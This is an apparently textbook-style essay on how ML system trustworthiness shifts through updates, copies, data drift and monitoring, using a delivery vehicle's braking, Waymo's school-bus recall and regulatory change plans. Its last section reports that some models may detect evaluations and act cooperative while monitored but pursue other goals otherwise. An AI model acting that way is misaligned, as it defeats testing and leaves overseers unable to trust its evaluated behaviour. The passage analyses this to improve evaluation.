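A model that keeps learning in use has no such pause unless its makers create one. If each of 50 vehicles learns from the streets it drives on, the fleet has 50 slightly different detectors after a week, and a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other 49.

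Frequent learning also leaves little evidence about any one version. The 1,000 autumn encounters were spread over 90 days, or about 11 a day. If the whole fleet shared a detector that learned every night, each version would meet about 11 pedestrians before the next one replaced it. Even if a version braked for all 11, that would rule out only braking rates below about 76%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates below 99% would take 299 stops without a miss, or about 27 days of encounters with the same version.

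Engineers could pool the results of successive nights if each version differs little from the one before. That may well be true, but they would have to test it. A more cautious design lets a candidate version learn in the background while the approved version drives, and promotes the candidate only after it passes a test. This turns continual learning into a series of updates, so the system responds more slowly to new conditions.

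### When one version is a copy of another

*Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) offers a formal way to ask whether a verdict on a system carries over to a copy of it. The paper describes a system as a learning algorithm and its training data. A copy keeps one of these and changes the other. In the paper's example, a bank makes two copies of its credit-scoring model, one by retuning the algorithm on the same historical records and the other by retraining the original algorithm on records from a local branch. This is a broad use of "copy", since a copy may share no fitted parameter values with the original.

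To compare the two systems, engineers give both the same description of a case, such as "pedestrian ahead, dark, wet road", and record the probability of each possible output. Let fᵢ be the original's probability for output *i* and gᵢ the copy's. Ceragioli and Primiero define four grades, which they illustrate with software that rates hepatitis as absent, minor, moderate, major or extreme, for users who care mainly about the last three:

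| Grade of the copy | Condition | Hepatitis software |
|---|---|---|
| Justifiably Trustworthy | gᵢ = fᵢ for every output | Same probabilities for all five ratings |
| Equally Trustworthy | gᵢ = fᵢ for the relevant outputs | Same probabilities for moderate, major and extreme |
| Weakly Trustworthy | gᵢ ≥ fᵢ for the relevant outputs, and both systems use the same set of possible outputs | Somewhat higher probabilities for those three |
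| Almost Trustworthy | gᵢ ≥ fᵢ for the relevant outputs | The same, even if the copy never gives the rating "minor" |

The last two grades are precautionary because understating the risk of serious hepatitis could leave a patient untreated, while overstating it may only lead to another test.

All four grades are relative to the original, so even a perfect copy of a detector that misses wheelchair users is Justifiably Trustworthy.

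Engineers can learn different things from a successful copy, depending on which part they changed. If two different algorithms trained on the same records both avoid bias, Ceragioli and Primiero see a reason to credit the data, since a safeguard built into one algorithm would not explain the other's behaviour. If the same diagnostic algorithm gives the same answers after training on patient data from two hospitals, either the algorithm is good at ignoring spurious patterns or the two sets of patients are more alike than they seem. Ceragioli and Primiero recommend repeating the comparison with more data sets and cases to guard against coincidence.

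If sentencing software treats ethnic groups alike after training on carefully selected cases but not after training on biased ones, the algorithm itself does not protect against biased data. An update often changes both the data and the algorithm, so engineers who want to know which change caused a problem have to build a version with only one of the changes.

The precautionary grades can let needless braking increase with every update. Suppose "brake" is the relevant output and the original system brakes needlessly on 0.1% of approaches to a clear crossing. If each of five updates doubled this rate, every new version would count as a Weakly Trustworthy copy of its predecessor, but the last would brake needlessly on 3.2% of these approaches. Treating "carry on" as relevant too would not help. The two probabilities add up to 100%, so neither could rise without the other falling, and only an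 exact match would pass. Engineers can avoid the problem by making two comparisons, with "brake" as the relevant output when a pedestrian is in the way and "carry on" when the road is clear.

Each grade holds along a chain of copies. If version 5 is a Weakly Trustworthy copy of version 4, and version 6 of version 5, for the same outputs, then version 6 is a Weakly Trustworthy copy of version 4. But Ceragioli and Primiero also prove that two identical systems can drift apart for ever through copies each graded Almost Trustworthy. For example, vehicles in two towns might both brake in 60% of some difficult encounters. If each update removes half of the remaining misses in one town and a third in the other, then after three updates the vehicles brake in 95% and about 88% of those encounters. Each version is at least as good as its predecessor, but evidence from one town no longer applies to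 the other.

The definitions allow no tolerance, so a system that falls from 99.50% to 99.49% loses every grade. A tolerance, like the threshold D'Asaro and colleagues use to compare intended and observed frequencies, would make the grades usable with real measurements. But earning a grade at each update would then no longer guarantee that grade across the whole series. If each update may lose up to 0.3 percentage points, four updates can lower a braking rate from 99.5% to 98.3% without breaking the rule. Engineers who allow a tolerance should therefore compare each new version with the originally approved version as well as the previous one.

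### An update to the braking function

Version 4 of the braking function stopped for 978 of 1,000 pedestrians in autumn. Suppose its makers re-sort those encounters by what the camera had to cope with, counting well-lit streets at dusk as good light and gloomy, rainy afternoons as dark and wet. They then train version 5 with many more dark, wet images and measure it in the same conditions:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Version 4 | Version 5 |
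|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 74% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Dark and wet | 26% | 93.1% | 98.5% |
| Average | 100% | 97.8% | 99.0% |

The new average is 0.74 × 99.2 + 0.26 × 98.5, or 99.02%, so version 5 meets a requirement of 99% on average. It fails a requirement of at least 99% in each scenario, because it reaches only 98.5% in the dark and wet. It also fails a rule that nothing may get worse, because it lost 0.3 points in good light. That loss means it is not even an Almost Trustworthy copy of version 4, since Ceragioli and Primiero extend their grades to a set of cases only if the copy passes in every one.

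In 1,000 autumn encounters, version 4 misses 22 pedestrians and version 5 would miss about 10. Version 5 would miss roughly two more people in good light but 14 fewer in the dark and wet. A rule that keeps version 4 on the road to protect pedestrians in good light therefore leads to about 12 more misses overall, which is hard to justify to people who walk home after dark. The rule is still useful because drivers have learned when they can rely on the function, and a version that improved the average by becoming much worse by day would fail more often when they expect it to work.

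Both versions fail the requirement for every scenario, so it does not help anyone choose between them. If the makers excluded dark, wet conditions from the operational design domain, both would pass and version 4 would be better. Even without that exclusion, version 4 misses fewer pedestrians on any route where more than about 95% of encounters are in good light. Version 5 is an improvement for this fleet in this season, but its average is only slightly above 99% and drops below that once dark, wet encounters make up more than about 29% of the total.

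A sensible release rule would set a minimum level of performance for each scenario and limit how far performance in any scenario may fall between versions. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of data, because testers would need around 11,000 good-light encounters with each version to reliably detect a fall from 99.5% to 99.2%.

Replaying the same recordings through both versions is more efficient. Suppose that, in 10,000 recordings, version 4 misses 50 pedestrians and version 5 misses 80. If 35 of them are the same people, version 5 detects 15 people that version 4 missed and misses 45 that version 4 detected. Those 45 recordings may have something in common, such as low sun or umbrellas, which you couldn't see from the two percentages alone. Two versions with identical scores can also miss entirely different people.

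### Old skills lost in training

The small decline in good light is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same fitted numbers for many skills. Training on dark images adjusts those numbers to reduce errors on dark images, and unless the training set also contains old examples, the loss function does not penalise worse performance by day.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured severe forgetting in a language model in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They taught the model new facts in three ways, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, some of which it could answer before. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change all the model's parameters, cut its score by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones, cut it by 71%. Their method changes only the parts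 of a built-in memory that the new facts use much more than other text does, and it cut the score by 11%.

The model learned the new facts equally well in each case, so a test of those facts alone would have rated the three methods the same, even though one made the model forget most of what it knew before. This is weak evidence of how much a pedestrian detector would forget, since the task and the model are very different and developers of driving software usually keep old images in the training set. But it is a good reason to repeat the old tests after every update. For a system that learns in use, somebody has to decide how often to repeat them and what to do with the vehicles on the road if the system fails a test.

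### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can't reassess a product after every small change or ignore changes altogether. The EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore both let a manufacturer describe future changes when it first applies for approval.

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system already on the market. Its logic is:

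substantial = not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the intended purpose)

"Compliance" refers to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under the same paragraph, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them during the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

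Most of the Act does not apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval law, but version 5 can still illustrate the test. If the makers had announced at the outset that they would retrain on dark, wet images and stated how far performance might move in each condition, the update would not be substantial. If they had announced nothing, someone would have to decide whether losing 0.3 points in good light "affects" compliance. "Affects" covers changes in either direction, so a large unplanned improvement might count too.

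The provision for learning systems is demanding because the provider must determine in advance how *performance* will change, as well as how the system will. If a provider could predict performance exactly, there would be little reason for the system to learn. The practical answer is probably to state limits on the changes and the tests that will enforce them, but the Act does not say how wide those limits may be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

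There is some time left to write them. Amendments to the Act, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates in its *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws listed in Annex I.

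For medical devices, the FDA calls its version a predetermined change control plan. It issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the modifications, which the FDA wants to be few, specific and testable;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users;
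- an assessment of their benefits and risks, one by one and together.

A manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes in brain scans might expect hospitals to buy a new model of scanner. The plan therefore provides for retraining on images from that scanner and sets minimum detection rates for the new and old scanners. If the retrained version meets both, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If it falls short on the old scanner, the plan does not cover the release. Changing the software to detect tumours would also fall outside the plan, because the device must stay within its intended use.

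The FDA's guidance also recommends comparing the modified device with the unmodified one and considering the cumulative effect of all planned changes. This addresses the weakness of tolerances in a chain of copies, where losses that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable one.

The two rules are based on different ideas of what the regulator is certifying. The AI Act is closest to defining trustworthiness as a list of characteristics, combined with the ISO/IEC idea that a supplier must be able to show that it meets expectations. An update that left performance unchanged but disabled the event log could be a substantial modification, because record-keeping is on the list. The FDA's approach is closer to defining trustworthiness as doing what was intended, with evidence, since the manufacturer must show that a device remains safe and effective for its intended use. The two sets of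 rules overlap considerably, since each also requires some of what the other emphasises.

Both also base part of the verdict on the manufacturer instead of the product. When a regulator accepts a plan, version 5 does not exist yet, so the approval depends on whether the manufacturer's tests can catch a bad version and whether the manufacturer will act on the results. The manufacturer can set a pass mark only for problems it has thought of.

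### Waymo's school-bus software

On 20 August 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, released software meant to improve its cars' predictions of what other road users will do. After the release, the cars began to drive past stopped school buses, although the planned change would have sounded harmless.

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, and only the predictions it used had changed, so testing each part on its own could easily have missed the problem.

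The software prioritized keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped while children might be crossing. Cars running this release reached most streets in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix that removed this priority. By the time Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December, all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

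The faulty release might have looked excellent if judged by its average performance. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If that means at least 2,000, the cars had at least 14,000 encounters during the seven weeks of the citations, and the 12 citations amount to fewer than one per thousand encounters. The true violation rate was higher, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and report it. Even so, a requirement that the cars handle 99% of encounters correctly could have let the release through, while a rule that nothing may get worse would have stopped it, provided that the tests included a stopped school bus.

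The company made a similar appeal to averages when it announced the recall. It claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, but it doesn't address a parent's concern about school bus stops, where the law applies to every encounter.

Whether the fix restored the intended behaviour is still in dispute. On 24 November, a week after Waymo finished installing it, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had made an appropriate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The official cited 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. By late January the district had counted 23, and its spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall.

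The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

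This sequence differed from the one in the recall report. The software stopped, requested help and followed the answer, so it may have done what its designers intended at each step. If the "system" is only the software, the repair could have worked perfectly and still not have prevented this incident. If the system includes the people who advise it, as it would under Tate's definition, it failed in the same situation as before. The danger to children boarding the bus is the same whichever part was at fault. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

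Later in 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the fix. Austin had already counted 19 of its 23 incidents by 24 November, so the agency was probably using a wider or later set of cases. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as aiming to identify what caused the incidents after the fix, so the possible explanations include an incomplete repair, a new fault and mistakes by remote staff.

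In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety specialist Philip Koopman counts what seem to be two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says a problem is fixed. He also points out that, while it worked on the software, Waymo could have protected children by staying off the roads when buses were running, as Austin's schools had asked, or by putting safety drivers in the cars.

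Waymo could answer his question better by replaying the recorded violations through the old and new software and letting outsiders see the results, including what happened whenever the car consulted a remote assistant. The company has instead said that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. To judge that record, a regulator would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars have met since then and how many of those buses had a camera running.

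## When the world or the setting changes and the system does not

Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses after a software release, so the engineers could look for the cause in that release. The delivery vehicle ran the same software in summer and autumn, but it braked for a smaller share of pedestrians in autumn. Whether it lost its trustworthiness depends partly on what caused the extra misses.

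### Why the total fell

If the makers sort both seasons by what the camera had to cope with, as they did to compare versions 4 and 5, the encounters divide like this:

| | Good light | Dark and wet | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 945 of 950 (99.5%) | 47 of 50 (94.0%) | 992 of 1,000 (99.2%) |
| Autumn | 736 of 740 (99.5%) | 242 of 260 (93.1%) | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) |

The rates within each condition barely moved, but the share of dark, wet encounters rose from 5% to 26%. Applying the summer rates to the autumn mix separates the two effects:

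0.74 × 99.47% + 0.26 × 94.0% = 98.05%

If the vehicle had performed exactly as well as before in each condition, it would therefore have missed 19 or 20 people in autumn. It missed 22. The change in the mix of conditions accounts for 11 or 12 of the 14 additional misses, and chance could easily explain the rest.

As with the earlier split into daylight and dusk, the vehicle is trustworthy in summer but not in autumn under a definition based on the average, and it is never trustworthy under one that requires 99% in every condition.

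A vehicle can lose a property without changing, just as a key stops opening a door when the landlord changes the lock. "Brakes in 99% of encounters" describes the vehicle and its streets together. At its summer rates, the vehicle reaches 99% on average only if no more than about 8.6% of encounters are dark and wet. This limit was the same in July and November, though it is rough because it rests on so few dark encounters.

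The makers could include this limit in their claim. Zheng and colleagues recommend "assume-guarantee" contracts, which list the assumptions under which a component should work, such as sensor quality and weather, and what its outputs should achieve. When an assumption fails, the component should report that it is working in a degraded state. A contract for the vehicle could promise 99% on average as long as dark, wet encounters stay below 8%. If they reached 8% in autumn, the promise would not apply for that period, but this would not show that the vehicle had got worse.

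The same calculation applies if the courier company moves the vehicle to a rainier town. If 15% of encounters there are dark and wet, the company should expect a braking rate of about 98.7% from the first day. This assumes that the rate within each condition stays the same. It may not if the town has trams or unfamiliar school uniforms, and a breakdown by light would not reveal problems unrelated to light.

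### An alarm based on errors

Nobody wants to wait until the end of the season to find out about the extra misses. Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed an automatic alarm in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), and *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) calls it one of the most popular drift detectors. Its premise is that a learning system's error rate should not rise while the world stays the same. After each case *i*, the detector updates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation:

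sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / i)

It also keeps p_min and s_min, the values from the point at which pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It gives a warning when

pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and declares drift when

pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

By the end of summer, the vehicle had missed 8 of 1,000 pedestrians, so its error rate p was 0.008, with a standard deviation s of 0.0028. These values put the drift level at about 0.0165. By the end of autumn, the vehicle had missed 30 of 2,000 pedestrians, so p was 0.015 and s was 0.0027. Their sum, 0.0177, is above the drift level and triggers an alarm.

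If the misses were evenly spread, the warning would come after about 240 autumn encounters and the alarm after about 670. At 11 encounters a day, the warning would take three weeks and the alarm two months. The detector is slow because it averages every new miss with a thousand summer encounters. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes the Early Drift Detection Method as better suited to gradual drift. This method instead tracks the number of cases between errors. For the vehicle, that number falls from about 125 in summer to 45 in autumn.

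The original rule raises no alarm when run separately on each condition. In good light the sum ends at 0.0071, against a drift level of 0.0123 from the summer. In the dark and wet it ends at 0.082, against 0.161. This is consistent with the alarm on the totals, because the fleet is missing a larger share of the people it encounters even though the pedestrian detector is about as good as ever in each condition.

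After an alarm, Gama and colleagues train a new model on only the cases since the warning. For the vehicle, that would mean about 430 encounters, far too few to train a pedestrian detector, and it would discard the summer images the vehicle will need again in June. The remedy makes more sense when the old answers have become wrong, as they had in most of the artificial data sets they tested. On one of these, a neural network finished with an error rate of 0.2% with the drift detector and 35.1% without it. They also tested real records from an Australian electricity market. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data mispredicted 18.7% of price movements on the final day, compared with 10.4% for one trained on the data the drift detector selected. For a perceptron, a very simple model, the drift detector made little difference on several data sets.

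The detector also needs a record of enough cases before it starts. The ready-made version in scikit-multiflow, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*, waits for 30 by default, because a single case has too much influence early on. Thirty is too few for a vehicle that misses 0.8% of pedestrians, because it has a 79% chance of missing nobody in its first 30 encounters. Both recorded values would then be zero, and the next miss would raise an alarm. In an example from the Frouros software library, the detector waits until it has processed a whole warm-up data set. The summer encounters could serve as that data set here.

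All these rules require someone to identify the errors, and the vehicle's log omits people the vehicle never detected. Automation can make this harder. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals usually find mistakes by auditing cases where readings disagree, and can't do so once radiologists no longer report on the X-rays. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software has classified as normal. To check the vehicle, people could watch randomly chosen street video, including video from periods when the log is empty.

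### An alarm based on inputs

Inputs are available immediately and need no correct answers. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) advise assessors to compare the training data with data from the place where the system works. A common way to do this is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Engineers choose a feature they can measure, such as the brightness of an image. For every brightness *x*, they work out the share of older images no brighter than *x*, called F(x), and the same share for recent images, G(x). The test uses the largest gap between them:

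D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

With *n* older and *m* recent images, there is an alarm at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 √((n + m) / nm)

Suppose the dark, wet encounters are those below a certain brightness. They make up 5% of the summer images and 26% of the autumn ones, so the gap at that brightness is about 0.21. For 1,000 summer encounters and one autumn week of 77, the threshold is about 0.16. One week with the average autumn mix would typically be enough to exceed it, whereas the alarm based on errors took about two months.

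But the test doesn't measure whether the vehicle responded correctly. If the kerb law from the earlier example of concept drift took effect, the vehicle would drive past people it should now stop for. The streets would look the same, so D would stay near zero. Adding more features to the comparison wouldn't help, because concept drift can leave p(x) unchanged.

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives two similar examples from medicine: a new laboratory instrument that shifts the measured values, and new treatment guidelines that change how predictors relate to outcomes. A test on inputs could detect the new instrument but might miss the new guidelines.

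The test also raises alarms over harmless changes. If the city installs brighter street lamps, the images change and D rises, although the vehicle may brake better than before. With enough data, even a trivial difference triggers an alarm. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 100,000 images in under an hour, and the threshold for comparing two sets of that size is only about 0.006. The formula also assumes independent images, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, which would cause even more false alarms.

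A better alarm would be based on a measure with a known connection to performance. The makers could count dark, wet encounters and act when their share passes 8.6%, the point at which the average should fall below 99%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold depends only on how much difference chance could produce, not on how many people the vehicle misses.

### Prediction intervals that adapt to errors

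A system can also respond to change by stating more uncertainty. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a simple way to do this.

It builds on a standard method called conformal prediction. In the earlier example, software predicts the stopping distance each time the driver brakes. Engineers collect past prediction errors and find that 90% of them are smaller than 1 metre. The software then reports its prediction plus or minus 1 metre, and if future stops resemble the past ones, about 90% of these intervals will contain the true distance. When wet leaves cover the road, the errors grow and more of the intervals miss the true distance.

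Gibbs and Candès adjust the width after every outcome. Let α be the share of intervals that may fail, here 0.1, and αₜ the value that the software uses to choose the width at step *t*. Let errₜ be 1 if the true distance fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The update is:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With the value of 0.005 used in the experiments, a failure lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval, while a success raises it by 0.0005, which tends to narrow the next one. Nine successes cancel out one failure, so αₜ stops drifting only when about one interval in ten fails. A larger γ makes the method adapt faster, but the widths also fluctuate more.

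Whatever process produces the data, the observed share of failures after T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With these settings, the limit after T stops is 181/T. After 1,000 stops it is 18.1 percentage points, so up to 28% of the intervals could have failed without breaking the guarantee. The limit falls to one percentage point after 18,100 stops, or about three months at 200 stops a day.

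The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so every failure could happen on wet leaves, where the driver most needs a good estimate. Widening the interval doesn't shorten the stopping distance, and if αₜ drops below zero, the method gives an interval of unlimited width, which is always correct but useless.

The original paper includes a bound for shorter periods. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), however, that bound requires a known amount of drift, data generated by a hidden Markov model, and a prediction model that is never refitted, and none of these conditions is realistic in practice. The 2022 paper offers a method that does not require them.

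Gibbs and Candès tried their original method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and it performed well on all of them. They show four stocks for which intervals with a fixed α clearly failed, including the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The method suits stock prices because the true value arrives every day. It also suits stopping distances, which the vehicle can measure within seconds. It doesn't suit pedestrian detection, because software that misses a pedestrian gets no signal that it should have braked.

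### Decay in systems left unchanged

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) carried out an early systematic study of how models age, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They paired four standard types of model with 32 data sets on weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it on a randomly chosen later date. They divided the error on that date by the error at the time of training, so a value of 2 means the error had doubled.

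Performance got worse over time in 91% of the pairs, but that figure doesn't measure how much worse it got. The tests were simulations on historical data, and nobody was relying on the predictions.

Vela and colleagues excluded data sets with abrupt changes, yet some models worked well for a year and then failed suddenly. On the same weather data, a neural network failed this way while a simple linear model stayed accurate. Other models stayed accurate for years despite obvious drift. This is more evidence against relying on inputs alone, because the same drift can make one model fail without affecting another. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which a monitor that tracks only the average would miss.

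*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four AI systems through 18 to 24 months of clinical use at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their decision thresholds during that time. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a system assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

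| System | Ranking score: before use, months 0–5, later | Calibration slope: before use, months 0–5, later | Usual wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: patients getting worse in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: support for diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

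In the first six months, the ranking scores of systems A and B fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only the ranking scores would have noticed the problem late. Calibration matters whenever a system acts on a probability threshold. A sepsis alert that overestimates risk goes off too often, and a braking function that brakes at a 1% probability of a person would likewise brake too often if it overestimated that probability.

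Changes in the patients explained little of the decline. For system A, a rise of one standard deviation in the share of missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. For patient demographics, the figure was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These associations don't prove that missing data caused the decline. Four systems in one organisation also can't show how common such decline is elsewhere, and Kopanitsa did not study whether patients were harmed.

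The finding is still useful, because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, while the true outcome may not be known for weeks. Few hospitals seem to monitor AI this systematically. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring of AI in radiology often relies on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events.

Some models last much longer. In *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), a satellite-image classifier stayed acceptable for about five years on average after training, and significant drift appeared only after about six. A rival method was more accurate at first but retained less of its relative performance, so high initial accuracy is poor evidence that a model will last.

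A better test uses data from after the training period. *Drift Happens* (2026) arranges such tests in a grid, with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each period of test data. Ordinary testing fills in only the diagonal, where the training and test data come from the same period, and a model can do well there even if it fails on later data. If the makers of the delivery vehicle had trained a version on images up to June of the previous year and tested it on images from that November, they would probably have found the autumn problem before selling any vehicles.

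Monitoring an industrial plant also involves choosing between catching sudden change and catching gradual change. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) trains a model on normal operation of a small but working water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. The system raises an alarm when the model's error jumps by more than a set threshold from one ten-second interval to the next, which should happen about once every three hours in normal operation. More frequent alarms would suggest that the plant no longer resembles the training data. But an error that crept up over several months might never trigger the alarm, so the design is better suited to detecting cyberattacks than a pump that is slowly wearing out.

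Research on vehicle perception often compares conditions instead of following the same vehicles for years. In a night-time rain scenario in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), for example, the system's confidence rose and then dropped, which could delay its reaction. This is a reason to keep separate figures for rainy nights, but it doesn't show how quickly a fleet's performance declines.

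### Monitoring in practice

In 2025 a NIST centre asked people who build, use and evaluate AI what makes monitoring difficult. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) reports their answers. The centre held one workshop for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one for 157 participants. (These figures add up to 216, although the report puts the total at over 250.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from citations and participants' suggestions.

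From this material they drew six categories of monitoring. The examples here apply them to the delivery vehicle:

| Category | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Braking rate in each condition |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs that fail to upload |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | Drivers who switch the function off |
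| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to blind the camera |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | The new rule about people at the kerb |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people still feel able to walk in the city |

Of the six kinds of monitoring, functionality monitoring is closest to the definition of trustworthiness as doing what was intended, while the six together resemble a list of characteristics. A vehicle could pass on functionality but fail on compliance the day the law changed, if its makers had not yet updated their statement of what it was meant to do.

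Participants named several obstacles to detecting drift. Correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. Many organisations haven't recorded a baseline or decided how large a deviation should prompt action, so they may not act even on a clear decline. Some changes show up only over long periods, so detecting them takes more logging and patience. One participant asked how a close link between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift. For instance, if the makers kept the vehicle in the depot every rainy evening, its braking rate would look stable, but the records would contain almost nothing about how it performs in the dark and wet.

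Participants also disagreed, or had no answer, on how often to monitor and whether to do so at regular intervals or in response to particular events. Using both makes sense for the vehicle. Everyone can predict when the clocks will go back, so a check can be planned for then, and a monthly check might catch a tilted camera that no event would reveal.

Rao and colleagues describe opinions and published concerns, mainly about generative AI. They did not measure how often systems drift or test any monitoring method. Their workshop quotations come from notes, not recordings. The report is therefore good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but weaker evidence about which obstacle is most serious.

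### When the test is a different setting

Rao and colleagues also report that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Papers in their review warn that a model might appear cooperative while it is monitored and pursue other goals when the risk of detection is low. Its behavior would then change between testing and deployment even though its parameters stayed the same.

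A test estimates the probability of correct behaviour during a test:

P(correct | test)

What a buyer or a pedestrian cares about is

P(correct | use)

A system's performance in tests can differ from its performance in use without any deception. Suppose a vehicle's detector has learned to recognise the dummy that its makers use on the test track. The vehicle stops for the dummy in 999 of 1,000 trials but for only 97% of real people. The trials give a 95% interval of about 99.4% to almost 100%, which excludes the true rate in traffic. Ten times as many trials would narrow the interval, but it would still be around 99.9%.

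If a system behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the result applies only to its behaviour under test. The evidence in the assurance case is still accurate, but the argument connecting it to the claim no longer holds. The ISO/IEC definition also requires that a system's ability to meet stakeholders' expectations be verifiable. Tests that the system can recognise would not verify that ability in ordinary use, even if the system has it.

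Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise, for example by using recordings from real streets. They can also examine ordinary use, preferably through a source outside the system. A roadside camera is better than a special logging mode, because a learned component could behave differently if monitoring left a trace in its inputs.

A gap between performance in tests and in use does not by itself show that a model has recognised the test. If the vehicle scored 99.2% in trials with the summer mix of conditions and 97.8% on autumn streets, the weather could explain nearly all of the difference. Evaluators should compare test and street results within each condition, such as good light or rain, and investigate any gap that remains.
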